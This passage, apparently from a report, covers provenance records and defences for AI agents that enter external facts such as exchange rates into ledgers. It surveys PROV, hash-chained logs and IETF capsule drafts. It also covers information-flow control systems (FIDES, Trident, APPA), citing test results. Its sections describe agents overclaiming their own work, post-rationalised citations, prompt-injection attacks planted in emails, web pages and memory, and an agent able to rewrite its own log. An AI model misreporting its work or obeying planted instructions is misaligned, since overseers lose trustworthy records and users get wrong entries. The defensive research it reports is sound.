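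Khan and Bhuyan propose penalising a model whenever its citation follows the copied words. The check takes little compute and does not need a second model as a judge. The penalty would at least discourage this way of citing, though a model might learn to resist this one trick without becoming more honest about its sources in general.

The result is limited because the experiment did not let the agents run their own searches, as they had learned to do. A moved citation is also only indirect evidence of post-rationalisation. Once the researchers had added the words, the cartoon passage contained part of the answer, so a model could cite it while following the instruction to use the passages. The base model's first citation, to the passage about Ledger, may have been honest. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how easily matching words can redirect a citation and is not a direct count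 of false citations.

### Testing the citation for one figure

Suppose an agent enters 1.1599 as the euro rate for 21 May 2026 and links to the ECB's page of latest rates. A reviewer could apply the four tests like this:

| Test | How to check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open the link | Passes |
| Support | Compare the value, date, unit and direction with the page | Passes at first, then fails when the page shows a newer rate |
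| Reliance | Look in the agent's log for the page and the value it returned | Fails if the agent never fetched the page; otherwise likely but not certain |
| Purpose | Read the rule or contract that governs the entry | Passes if it names the ECB rate, fails for US customs |

A log can rule out that the model relied on a source, but it can't prove reliance, because the model may have received the page and still used its memory. The company can avoid this uncertainty by having ordinary software copy the value from the ECB's data file into the ledger, so that the model can't substitute a remembered figure.

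A reader who opens the link in December will find a different rate and can't tell from the page whether the agent made a mistake or the page has changed. The citation was right when the agent wrote it but no longer supports the entry, and a tool such as urlhealth would still label the link as live. If the link were dead, the reader would know the evidence was missing, but a live page with a different number makes a correct entry look wrong. Linking to a dated page or saved copy that shows the value the agent used would avoid this.

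A source can also lose its standing after someone has cited it. *sciwrite-lint* gives the example of a scientific paper that a journal has retracted for fabrication. A model with no record of the retraction will cite the paper as readily as any other. For a tax threshold, the equivalent would be an official notice that a later notice has replaced.

Many records, like the copper price list with no source column, have no room for a citation. The agent might give a link in its reply to the user and then write only the number in the list. Most of the measurements above come from sentences in answers and reports, and Hirsch and colleagues explicitly left out numbers in tables, so their results don't show how often agents keep a source with a figure in a ledger. A separate provenance record could hold the link, but only if someone has set one up and connected it to the entry.

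A number-only field can also lose a warning. When Abbas and colleagues changed the numbers in the passages, the largest Qwen model reported the passage's number in about a quarter of all its cases but also gave the one from its training and flagged the source as seemingly wrong. A reviewer would want to see that warning, but the field would accept only one of the two numbers.

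## Recording where a fact came from

A price list with no source column can still have a separate provenance record. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general standard for such records, PROV, in April 2013. The same terms can describe a painting, a second-hand car or a number in a ledger, so a company has to work out for itself how to apply them to an invoice.

### The PROV model

*PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines three basic types and seven core relations that connect them. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or the euro rate for 21 May. An activity, such as converting an amount, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's work. Here, "agent" covers people and organisations as well as AI agents.

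| Relation | What it connects | In the euro example |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity to an entity it draws on | The conversion used the ECB rate |
| wasGeneratedBy | An entity to the activity that produced it | The conversion produced the dollar amount |
| wasDerivedFrom | An entity to an earlier one that shaped it | The dollar amount depends on the ECB rate |
| wasInformedBy | An activity to an earlier one whose output it used | The conversion relied on a web search |
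| wasAttributedTo | An entity to the agent responsible for it | The ECB issued the rate |
| wasAssociatedWith | An activity to the agent responsible for it | The AI agent did the conversion |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent to the one it works for | The AI agent worked for the finance manager |

In PROV, saying that an entry was derived from a source is a stronger claim than saying that the source was used. If a painter mixes some paint but never applies it, Moreau and Missier would not normally treat the finished picture as derived from that paint. PROV does not specify how to establish that a derivation took place. If software adds a wasDerivedFrom link whenever an agent opened a page before writing a number, the link can point to a page that the number did not come from, as a post-rationalised citation does.

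### A record for one invoice

Suppose a company's accounting rule names the ECB rate for its books. At 14:20 UTC on 21 May 2026, shortly after the ECB normally publishes its rates, an agent converts the invoice for 100,000 euros. In PROV's notation, the record could look like this:

```
entity(inv:total-eur, [ex:amount="100000.00", ex:currency="EUR"])
entity(ecb:usd-2026-05-21, [ex:rate="1.1599",
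       ex:unit="USD per EUR", ex:asOf="2026-05-21"])
entity(co:rate-rule, [prov:type='prov:Plan',
       ex:text="Books use the ECB rate"])
entity(led:total-usd, [ex:amount="115990.00", ex:currency="USD"])

activity(co:convert, 2026-05-21T14:20:00Z, 2026-05-21T14:20:05Z)

agent(ecb:bank,    [prov:type='prov:Organization'])
agent(co:ai-agent, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(co:manager,  [prov:type='prov:Person'])

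used(co:convert, inv:total-eur, 2026-05-21T14:20:01Z)
used(co:convert, ecb:usd-2026-05-21, 2026-05-21T14:20:02Z)
wasGeneratedBy(led:total-usd, co:convert, 2026-05-21T14:20:05Z)
wasDerivedFrom(led:total-usd, inv:total-eur)
wasDerivedFrom(led:total-usd, ecb:usd-2026-05-21)
wasAttributedTo(ecb:usd-2026-05-21, ecb:bank)
wasAssociatedWith(co:convert, co:ai-agent, co:rate-rule)
actedOnBehalfOf(co:ai-agent, co:manager, co:convert)
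```

The accounting rule appears as a plan, PROV's term for the steps an agent intends to follow. A reviewer can start at the dollar amount and follow the links back to the rate, its issuer and the rule behind the choice.

The prefix "prov:" marks terms from the standard, and "ex:" marks terms the company made up, including those for the unit and the as-of date. PROV can record when the agent used the rate, but it has no specific term for the date on which the rate holds. Another company might call that date "valueDate", and software reading both sets of records would need to translate between the two terms.

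The record names the rate for 21 May rather than the ECB's page of latest rates, because that page shows a new figure every working day. For the same reason, Moreau and Missier treat the BBC's news home page on 3 April 2012 and the next day's page as different entities. PROV can also record when an entity expires. The standard's example is a two-for-one beer offer that ends with happy hour. Finland's customs rate for March could likewise be recorded as expiring on 31 March.

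A company can also put the whole record into a bundle. The bundle is itself an entity, so the company can record who wrote it and when. This is useful when the AI agent may have written the record of its own work.

### Prompts, responses and tool calls

The invoice record shows the conversion as one activity and leaves out that the agent ran a search, received several pages and chose one. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover these steps.

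In their provenance model, each tool use and each language model call is an activity. A language model call is linked to its prompt, its response, and the model's name, provider and settings. A tool use is linked to any language model calls that informed it. A decision by the agent is an entity, so later steps can refer back to it.

For the invoice, this would add the search and the model's reply containing 1.1599. If the company later discovered that an agent had copied a reversed rate from the currency website, it could also follow the links from that search to every other invoice that used the result. An ordinary chat log usually has no links to the ledger, so someone would have to look for the other invoices by hand.

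Souza and colleagues tried the system on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A model chooses settings for each layer from the scores of a physics simulation, and each choice influences the next, so a single bad decision can spread through the printed part. The team demonstrated how to trace a result through the graph but did not measure how many errors people found that way. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development.

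The software records tools and model calls that a developer has marked or wrapped in the program's code. A company would have to check that its developers had not missed a tool, because an unmarked search could leave a gap in the record where the external fact came in.

### Evidence for and against an entry

Suppose the agent is preparing a US customs entry. It reads the ECB's rate and the customs regulation, which rules out that rate, but enters the rate anyway. PROV can record that the agent used both pages, but it has no standard relation for recording that the regulation contradicts the agent's choice. The company could define its own relation, but other software would not be able to interpret it.

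*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, makes this distinction central. It describes two views of an agent's run. Execution provenance is a graph of everything that happened and how the steps affected one another. Evidence tracing keeps the links that bear on whether a claim is justified, such as support and contradiction, and leaves out those that show only cause or procedure. Wang and colleagues point out that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting anything.

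The second view shows a "candidate" link when content may have passed from a page to a claim but nobody has recorded whether the page supports the claim. This is useful for official records because it keeps an unchecked source from looking like a confirmed one and gives reviewers a list of what remains to be checked.

The two kinds of link need different recording methods. Software can observe that an agent opened the customs regulation. But a person or a model has to read the regulation to record that it rules out the ECB rate, and that judgment may be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore include an attribute for how each part of the record was produced.

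None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets in the survey evaluates the complete provenance chain. Wang and colleagues found the works by following citations from 15 starting points, and no second person coded them independently, so they may have missed some. But the gap is consistent with the citation tests described earlier, which mostly measured one link at a time.

### The OASIS draft

PROV describes how something was produced. The standards body OASIS is working on a different kind of record, a set of labels that a supplier attaches to data before handing it over.

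In its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023), the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies that includes IBM and Pfizer, proposed labels for a dataset's source, legal rights, privacy, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and lineage, with a unique identifier for each dataset's metadata. The standards were mainly meant to help companies decide which data they could use. IBM cut the time it needed to clear third-party data by 58% when it tested them, according to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the charter for the committee that took over the work.

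The committee started from Version 1.0.0 of the Alliance's standards and planned to finish by late 2025, but the work took longer. In the ballot *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (Bobbitt, 2026), members voted on whether to approve a draft and open it to public review. The motion needed five votes from eight members and received six. OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) dates the draft 7 May 2026 and sets 12 June as the end of the public review. The May text is a committee specification draft, which is an early stage in the OASIS process, and is not an approved standard.

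OASIS's *Naming for DP Model and Specification* (2025), a discussion among committee members, sets out the structure of the Alliance's version in three groups:

| Group | Fields include |
|---|---|
| Source | Issuer and the issuer's address |
| Provenance | Format, generation method, generation period, origin, geography of origin |
| Use | Intended purpose, classification, consents, licence, copyright, patents, permitted and forbidden storage |

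One member described the contents of the committee's own tables at that point as a strawman to be replaced later, so the fields in the 2026 draft may differ.

It helps to record the issuer of an external fact separately from its origin. According to the CDP Institute, the Alliance's rules require the name of the legal entity that created the data, even when another organisation issues the dataset. Under these rules, the currency website would have to list itself as the issuer and the ECB as the origin. A reader would then know where to check the rate, but could not tell from the labels that the website had reversed it.

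PROV also lacks the "intended purpose" field. But the supplier fills it in and can't decide every use of its data. A Spanish company would presumably not learn from an ECB entry that the rates are official in Spain.

The labels suit datasets better than single values. The charter covers databases, tables and columns, as well as data that programs exchange directly. A label on a column works well if every figure in it comes from the ECB, but badly for the manufacturer's price list, where the copper price may come from an exchange and the next row from a supplier's email. A company could treat each fetched value as a one-item dataset, since the charter covers data from a web service. It would then be keeping fields for patents and consents on a single exchange rate, and would still have to add the unit.

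The charter excludes labels for misinformation and leaves that judgment to whoever uses the data. This is reasonable for a provenance standard, but a planted false rate could still have every field filled in.

### Logs that reveal changes

A provenance record is poor evidence if the agent, or a person hiding a mistake, can rewrite it without being noticed. A common protection uses a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file or text. Changing even one character changes the hash.

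In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it. For three log entries recording the fetch, the conversion and the posting of the invoice, H stands for the computation and + joins two pieces of text:

h₁ = H(fetch)
h₂ = H(h₁ + conversion)
h₃ = H(h₂ + posting)

If someone changes 1.1599 to 1.1499 in the first entry, h₁ no longer matches, and recomputing h₁ changes h₂ and h₃ as well. An auditor who kept a copy of h₃ would notice. Without that copy, a person who controls the log could change the entry and recompute all three fingerprints without being detected. They could also delete the last entry and leave a shorter chain that looks complete. The protection therefore depends on keeping a recent fingerprint where the log's owner cannot change it.

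*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that runs on a scientist's own computer and keeps two records. The agent writes a lab notebook of its hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions, and the application separately logs the agent's actions. The paper's title describes the notebook as hash-chained, but the safeguards the paper explains are mainly that both records are append-only and that the log contains a fingerprint of each file the agent read or wrote.

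The second log is needed because an agent's account of its own work isn't independent evidence. In an earlier test by the same team, the most common failure was claiming too much, found in 31.4% of assessments. Each line of the log gives the tool, its inputs, the time, the model and the files involved. Links between steps and files are also labeled. "Observed" means the application detected the connection, "inferred" means another step might explain it, and "declared" means the model's output is the only source for it. The application never relabels a declared link as observed. A similar label on the invoice would show whether the software copied the information from the ECB's file or only the agent attributed it to the ECB.

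When the agent changes a file that a notebook entry cites, the application marks the citation as out of date. The notebook can also link an observation to a hypothesis it supports or refutes, which is close to the support links in Wang and colleagues' survey. But the latest link that isn't neutral sets the hypothesis's status, so one weak observation can override several stronger earlier ones.

There are two gaps in how external facts are recorded. The first is that the fingerprints cover files in the project's folder, so a rate that the agent reads on a web page and never saves apparently has no fingerprint of its own. Saving the page first would solve this. The second gap is in the log. Brueckner and colleagues stress that the agent has no tool for writing to the log, but it is a plain text file in the project folder, and the agent can run commands with the user's own permissions. A command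 could therefore alter the file unless some other barrier prevents it. A hash chain with an outside copy would help here.

The team compared its assistant with two commercial platforms on 20 research tasks and scored it higher on reproducibility. The comparison isn't evidence that the log helps, because it covered only the files each platform delivered. The company also ran the evaluation itself.

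### Linking an action to the belief behind it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, already has a framework for storing fingerprints where their owner cannot alter them. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations can register signed statements with a separate service, which keeps a log that only grows and issues a receipt for each statement. The framework became an IETF Proposed Standard in June 2026. Two proposals to apply it to AI agents have a much weaker status.

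Mih (2026), in *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT*, proposes a small record, or capsule, for every action an agent attempts. The capsule shows whether the action went ahead, failed, timed out or was blocked. It also separates sending an instruction from seeing its result. For the invoice, it could show that the agent tried to post 115,990 dollars and that the ledger confirmed the entry. Blocked actions get capsules too, because no one could prove from a log of successes alone that any safeguard had ever worked.

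The capsule would not explain why the agent thought the rate was 1.1599. Rampalli (2026), in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, proposes adding that information. The addition has three main parts:

- a reference to the permission for this particular action
- a fingerprint of the agent's memory up to the decision, which commits the company to what the memory contained
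- a claim that the decision did not depend on any quarantined memory, meaning content that the system has set aside because it did not come from the user

An auditor with access to the memory records could look up what kind of source the rate came from and test the third claim. In Rampalli's example, a capsule can accurately record that an agent made a payment but omit that the reason for it came from a quarantined tool response.

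Labels that show whether the user supplied a piece of content only partly suit external facts. Almost every rate or threshold comes from outside, so the ECB's page and a planted page would both start as content the user did not supply, and the label alone can't distinguish them. A system can also use such labels to block an action, which involves the agent's design as well as its records.

Both drafts state the limits of what they can prove. Rampalli warns that "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty", since a perfectly preserved record may have been false from the start. Mih notes that a valid signature shows who held the signing key but not whether that person had authority over the action.

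Neither proposal has the IETF's endorsement. Each is an Internet-Draft by one author, and the IETF tells readers to cite such drafts only as work in progress. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it. Rampalli's expires on 6 January 2027 and Mih's on 28 May 2027. The two may also no longer be compatible, because Rampalli wrote for version 01 of the capsule, and version 06, from November 2026, no longer accepts capsules in earlier formats. A company could use the ideas now, but relying on the formats would be risky.

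### The fields an external fact needs

The euro invoice and the earlier mistakes suggest eleven fields for recording an external fact. The table compares them with PROV and with the Alliance fields that the OASIS committee started from. "Own term" means PROV can hold the information, but the company has to name the field itself.

| Field | For the euro invoice | PROV | Alliance fields |
|---|---|---|---|
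| Value, unit and direction | 1.1599 dollars per euro | Own term | None |
| Issuer and supplier | ECB, from its own data file | Attribution | Origin and issuer |
| As-of date | 21 May 2026 | Own term | Generation period, which may differ |
| Period in force | Until the next daily rate | Expiry of an entity | None |
| Edition | Saved copy with its fingerprint | Separate entity for each version | Identifier for the dataset's metadata |
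| Time of fetch | 14:20 UTC | Time of use | None |
| Steps to the entry | Multiply by 100,000 | Activity and derivation | Generation method |
| Purpose | The company's books | Own term | Intended purpose, from the supplier |
| Rule that names the source | The accounting rule and its date | Plan | None |
| Who entered it and for whom | AI agent, for the finance manager | Association and delegation | None |
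| Evidence for and against | Any page that gives a conflicting rate | Own term | None |

PROV comes closest because it can record everything on the list, but two companies using it could still produce records that don't match. The Alliance fields give more information about what a supplier intends and permits, and much less about a particular entry.

PROV-AGENT records what PROV records and adds much more detail about the steps that led to the entry and which person or model carried them out. It doesn't add a field for the as-of date or for the rule that names the source. The K-Dense log is strongest on the time, the steps and the edition, provided the agent saves its source as a file.

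The capsule holds sensitive material, such as a tool's raw output, only as a fingerprint. A company can use the fingerprint to prove that a saved rate sheet is the one the agent received, but if the sheet is lost, nobody can recover the rate from the fingerprint. The capsule can also include the results of fixed checks. A company could use one to record whether the rate came from the source named in its accounting rule, which would be more useful for this purpose than the signature.

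A small company probably doesn't need any of these systems in full. Four extra columns in the ledger for the issuer, the as-of date, a saved copy and the governing rule would have exposed most of the mistakes in the euro examples. Ordinary software should fill in as many of these columns as possible.

### Lineage and entitlement

The main objection to this record-keeping is that lineage, the chain of sources and steps behind a value, can't give anyone the authority to decide that value. A US customs entry that used the ECB exchange rate would still be wrong even if it had a perfect PROV record and a receipt from an outside service.

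A full record could do harm if reviewers take its detail as a sign that someone has approved the source. PROV's terms do little to prevent this. A record can mark something as a "primary source", but Moreau and Missier leave that judgment to the conventions of each field and accept that it is open to interpretation. A record can also show that a student acted for a supervisor, who acted for a department, without showing how much responsibility each has.

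A reviewer can't check whether a source was entitled to supply a fact without knowing which source the fact came from. If the ledger contains only 115,990 dollars, the reviewer can divide by 100,000, get 1.1599 and guess that the agent used the ECB rate. But the figure might have come from last year's rate sheet or a planted page and matched by chance. The reviewer has to know the actual source to compare it with the customs regulation.

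The W3C's record of its own publications illustrates how provenance and authority work together. W3C policy requires a request to the webmaster before each new working draft, and the director's approval before the first version of a document. Moreau and Missier show a provenance record that an auditor could use to check that the staff followed these rules. The auditor would need both the record, for the requests and the order of events, and the policy, for the authority.

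One way to avoid keeping lineage for every value is to have ordinary software fill a column only from the ECB's data service. The column's design then establishes where each figure came from, so the lineage can be recorded once for the whole column. The OASIS labels suit this case best. The method stops working as soon as someone can type over a figure.

The objection is therefore correct about what lineage can prove, but the solution is to keep lineage and add a second record, the approved source list, with each entry linked to the item on the list that justified it. The list needs its own provenance, including who approved each source and when the approval took effect. Otherwise an agent or an attacker could change the list and produce entries that appear to comply with it.

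### When an entry becomes evidence for itself

If a record doesn't show where a fact came from, later attempts to check it can also fail. Suppose that in January an agent copies a copper price from a hobbyist's website into the manufacturer's price list, which has no source column. In February another agent copies the price from the list into a cost report. In March a third agent is assigned to check the list. It searches the company's files, finds the same price in the report and marks the entry as confirmed.

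This is circular sourcing, and it happened without anyone planting the figure. The March agent seems to have two sources that agree, but the report took its figure from the entry it now supports, and the hobbyist is the only outside source. If the report ends up on a public website, agents at other companies may find it too.

*Memory Provenance Drift*, a glossary entry from the vendor Zealynx, describes the same loss of origin in an agent's memory, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

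Derivation links can expose the circle. Let A(x) stand for everything that x derives from, however many steps back. A document d then gives independent support to an entry x only if both of these hold:

1. x is not in A(d).
2. A(d) and A(x) have no source in common.

The February report fails the first condition because the price list is among its sources. If the February agent had copied the hobbyist's page directly, the report would have met the first condition but failed the second. The second condition also covers websites that republish the ECB's rates, because their agreement would count only once.

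For this to work, each version of the price list has to be a separate entity. Otherwise the January price and the "confirmed" price in March look like the same thing, and the record doesn't show which came first.

If the February agent kept no record of its source, A(d) is empty and the report wrongly passes as independent. Software should therefore treat a document of unknown origin as giving no support. Recording a derivation from everything an agent happened to read causes the opposite error. Nearly all of the company's documents would then share a source, and the test would reject genuine confirmation.

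A record of what the March agent read would help explain its mistake. *Memory Projection Records* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a signed record of the exact memory text that a system gave to a model for one request. A reviewer could use it to see whether the agent's memory had supplied the old price. But it can't repair a source record that was invalid to begin with, as Ferro and Schrock acknowledge. If nobody noted the hobbyist's website in January, the March agent can't recover it from the company's files. It would have to look up the price again at the exchange named in the contract.

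## Marking data as trusted or untrusted inside the agent

A provenance record helps someone trace a bad price after an agent has written it. The software that runs the agent can also block an entry before it is written if the entry depends on data it doesn't trust enough. To do this, it gives each piece of data an integrity label, which shows how far the system trusts the data's origin. This method, called information-flow control, dates back to the 1970s.

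### Two labels and one rule

The simplest version has two labels, trusted and untrusted. A user's request normally starts as trusted, and a web page or an outside email starts as untrusted. Anything derived even partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. Before a consequential action, such as a payment, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if it depends on untrusted data.

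This check looks only at the label, so a planted page with convincing certificates gets no further than a crude one.

The rule is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input affected its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did, so once a model has read one untrusted page, everything it produces afterwards is untrusted, including its decision about what to do next.

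### The invoice in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that applies these labels to AI agents. They write T for trusted and U for untrusted. The expression T ⊑ U means that trusted data may go wherever untrusted data may go, but not the reverse. The symbol ⊔, called the join, gives the label of a combination:

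T ⊔ T = T
T ⊔ U = U
U ⊔ U = U

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for 100,000 euros, and the finance manager asks an agent to enter it in dollars at the ECB rate. The request is T. The company has decided to trust the ECB's data file, so the rate of 1.1599 is also T. The invoice amount comes from an email that an outsider wrote, so it is U. The dollar amount depends on all three:

request ⊔ rate ⊔ invoice amount = T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U

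The result, 115,990 dollars, is therefore untrusted even though the rate came straight from its issuer.

The agent now tries to post the entry. FIDES has one label for the choice of tool, ℓ_f, and one for each value that goes into the tool, ℓ₁ to ℓₙ. Its strictest rule allows a consequential call only if every label is T:

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The entry fails this test because the amount is untrusted. In a basic agent, the account number and the decision to post would also be untrusted, because the model had read the email before choosing them.

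### How the untrusted label spreads

Security researchers call this spread "label creep." Reading a single email early in a task can prevent an agent from doing anything consequential for the rest of the task.

FIDES limits the spread by keeping untrusted values away from the model. When a tool returns an untrusted value, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_invoice_0.amount`. The model can pass that name to a conversion tool, then pass the name of the result to the ledger tool, without either number entering its context. The model's choice of account and its decision to post therefore remain T.

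The amount is still U, so the strictest rule would block the entry. A company could relax the rule to require T for the decision and the account but accept U for the amount. Costa and colleagues suggest something similar for messages, where the recipient must be trusted but the text may come from a web search. In a ledger, this would leave the external fact, the amount, unprotected.

Sometimes the agent needs to know what the sealed text contains, for example whether an email includes an invoice. FIDES can ask a second model that has no tools, and restrict the answer to yes or no or to a short list of options. A company can choose to accept such an answer from an untrusted source because it is too short to contain a hidden command. The answer can still be wrong, and a false "yes" to the question "Do customs rules allow the ECB rate?" would produce a wrong declaration.

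Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings, with commands planted in the data. When a basic agent ran on GPT-4o without checks, 152 attacks succeeded. None succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES when both had checks. The next table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
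|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Sealing values recovered some of the lost tasks in three of the settings. It made results worse in travel, because the checks allowed many of the tools anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because those tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent before a payment.

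The perfect security score is partly due to how the team assigned the labels. The team marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used that field, so the labels covered every attack in the test. A company would have to decide which fields to mark without a list of the attacks it will face.

### A payment below a cap

An agent that pays invoices has to use amounts from outside. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that allows this within limits. One language model plans the work without reading outside text, a second reads that text but has no tools, and a third writes the rules for the task before the agent opens any outside data. Ordinary software checks everything the three models produce.

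In the paper's main example, a user asks the agent to handle a caterer's invoice that a manager has forwarded. The company's administrator has limited payments to $5,000 each and to vendors on file. No trusted record contains the amount, so the number from the invoice stays untrusted, but the payment rule accepts it if it is below the cap. The account number must come from the company's vendor record. If the email gives new bank details, the new account number is untrusted and the software refuses the payment.

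This is a sensible way to treat the two values, since a wrong account can lose the whole payment while the cap limits the damage from a wrong amount. The cap does not ensure that the amount is correct, so an attacker who changed a 1,200-dollar invoice to 4,900 dollars would still get paid. It also does not catch figures that are too low, such as the 85,999 dollars that a reversed rate produced for an invoice worth 116,280. A ledger would also need a lower limit or a comparison with the purchase order.

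The payment also changes the account balance. Because the amount was untrusted, Trident marks the new balance as untrusted. Otherwise the planning model could use the balance to work out the amount, which it was not supposed to see. When a later task begins, Trident treats everything that earlier agent tasks wrote as untrusted.

This rule would have helped with the copper price that one agent copied from a hobbyist's website and another later "confirmed" from the company's own files. The second agent would have received both the price list and the cost report marked as untrusted. But the rule moves label creep from the agent into the records. If agents wrote most of a company's entries for a year, most of its books would be untrusted until someone checked them.

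Trident avoids label creep in the planning model by limiting how many bits of information that model receives from untrusted text. Telling the model whether an email contains an invoice uses one bit, and telling it which of three vendors sent the email uses log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With b bits in total, an attacker can steer the agent into at most 2ᵇ different courses of action, which is six for these two answers. The proof of this limit also counts signals such as a refused payment.

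An administrator can set a maximum number of bits, but the limit is loose in practice. The median run on the paper's benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers alone, which would allow more than 500,000 courses of action. The paper therefore credits its test results to the sealed values, the payment rules and the user's review of requests.

That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks. In nearly all of them, the agent must read outside text before it can decide what to do, and the attack is in that text. The table compares systems on the runs with an attack. "All approved" means a simulated user agreed to every request for permission.

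| System | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Attacks that succeeded, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks completed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 68.1% | 20.2% | 12.9% | 58.9% |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| FIDES, all approved | 6.5% | 36.6% | 6.0% | 75.2% |
| Trident, all approved | 4.1% | 54.2% | 3.4% | 64.4% |

FIDES without approvals was safe but almost useless on these tasks. Trident did much better, though with Sonnet 4.5 it completed fewer tasks than FIDES with approvals. No attack on this benchmark succeeded against either system if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

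When there was no attack, Trident also completed fewer AgentDojo tasks than agents without a defence. With GPT-4.1 it completed 68.0%, compared with 82.5% without a defence, and with Sonnet 4.5 it completed 79.4%, compared with 86.6%. Of the 48 failed ReplanInject runs that the team examined, only one failed directly because it needed the sealed text. Most of the others failed because a model made a mistake or stopped early.

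The team avoided the newest models because their training helps them resist these attacks. The results are therefore better evidence of how well the defences work than of how vulnerable a current agent is.

### Raising data to trusted

Under the basic rule, data can be relabeled from trusted to untrusted, but not the reverse. Endorsement is the exception, a deliberate step that relabels untrusted data as trusted after a check. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways for an agent to continue after the software blocks an action.

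One option is to ask a named authority, which can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The company registers each authority with a mandate that limits what it may approve. A finance manager's mandate might cover entries in supplier accounts but not changes to the vendor list. The authority approves one exact call, and the approval expires with that call. The data keeps its old label, so the approval permits one use of an untrusted value but is not endorsement in the strict sense.

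A sanitizer, a registered program that turns one piece of data into another, can endorse data. The company specifies in advance which labels the sanitizer may accept and produce. For the euro invoice, a sanitizer could take the rate that the agent found, fetch the ECB's file for the same date, and return a trusted rate if the two matched. But the agent's figure would then be unnecessary, since the program could use the ECB's. If a town's parking fee appears only in a scanned notice, a program may have nothing to compare it with.

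APPA can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted page. The copy may return only values in a form that the main agent fixed beforehand, such as a date, a decimal number or an item from a list. The software checks whether the answer fits the form, but not whether it is true. If the form required a number between 1.0 and 1.3 for dollars per euro, the software would reject the Treasury's 0.851, which is in euros per dollar, but accept the 1.0562 from an old copy of a Slovak rate sheet.

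Kravchenko and colleagues state that a malicious copy can return a false value that fits the form. The company has to decide whether a value that fits the form becomes trusted. If it decides badly, the system will label a wrong number as trusted, and later checks will accept it.

Across 1,320 protected test runs with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, no attack succeeded. The agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the tasks on AgentThreatBench, a set of short security tests, and 87% to 91% on Bench-Corp, which simulates longer office work. The protection reduced task completion on Bench-Corp only slightly. Versions with permissive rules completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the tasks there, but they let through 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks.

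The drop in completed tasks was larger for tasks that used the agent's memory. Under ordinary prompts, APPA completed 71 of 150, while a version of FIDES completed all 150. That version did not check what passed from memory to the user, and 103 of 150 memory attacks succeeded against it when the prompt encouraged the models to follow instructions in the data. Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the FIDES rules for this comparison themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with different rules.

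### Trusted is not the same as true or entitled

All three systems mainly protect an agent from instructions that an attacker has hidden in data, and their tests reflect this. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, they excluded those that changed some text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. An attack that put a false number in a summary could therefore go uncounted. *Trident* acknowledges that its system "does not judge whether content is true" and can't stop a misleading summary.

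In *Trident*, a trusted value is one that no attacker could have influenced, but it can still be wrong. In late 2018, for example, the ECB's own PDF files contained wrong historical rates, and a company that trusted the ECB's website would have marked those rates as trusted (T).

Labels still offer some protection against planted facts. An agent that may use only rates labeled T in its ledger can't enter a rate from a planted page, however many other pages agree with it. But this protection depends on the company declaring in advance which sources are trusted, and a single declaration can't cover every use of a rate.

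Giving each source one trust level, and allowing any source at or above a certain level for each purpose, can't capture the rules for some exchange rates. A customs entry can use the certified New York noon rate but not the rate at which BTV sells euros, so the noon rate would need the higher level. A payment through BTV must use BTV's rate and not the noon rate, so BTV's rate would need the higher level. Adding more levels doesn't remove the contradiction. APPA allows more than two levels, but they also form a single line from less to more trusted.

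### Labels for a purpose

A label could instead list the purposes for which a value is acceptable. FIDES already does something similar for privacy. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. The same rule would work for purposes:

invoice amount: {books, customs, payment}
ECB rate: {books}
dollar amount: {books, customs, payment} ∩ {books} = {books}

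The symbol ∩ means the elements that both sets share. The ledger would accept the dollar amount for the company's books, and the customs form would reject it. FIDES could probably handle these labels without a new design, because it needs only a consistent rule for ordering and combining them. None of the systems described here has been tested for this use.

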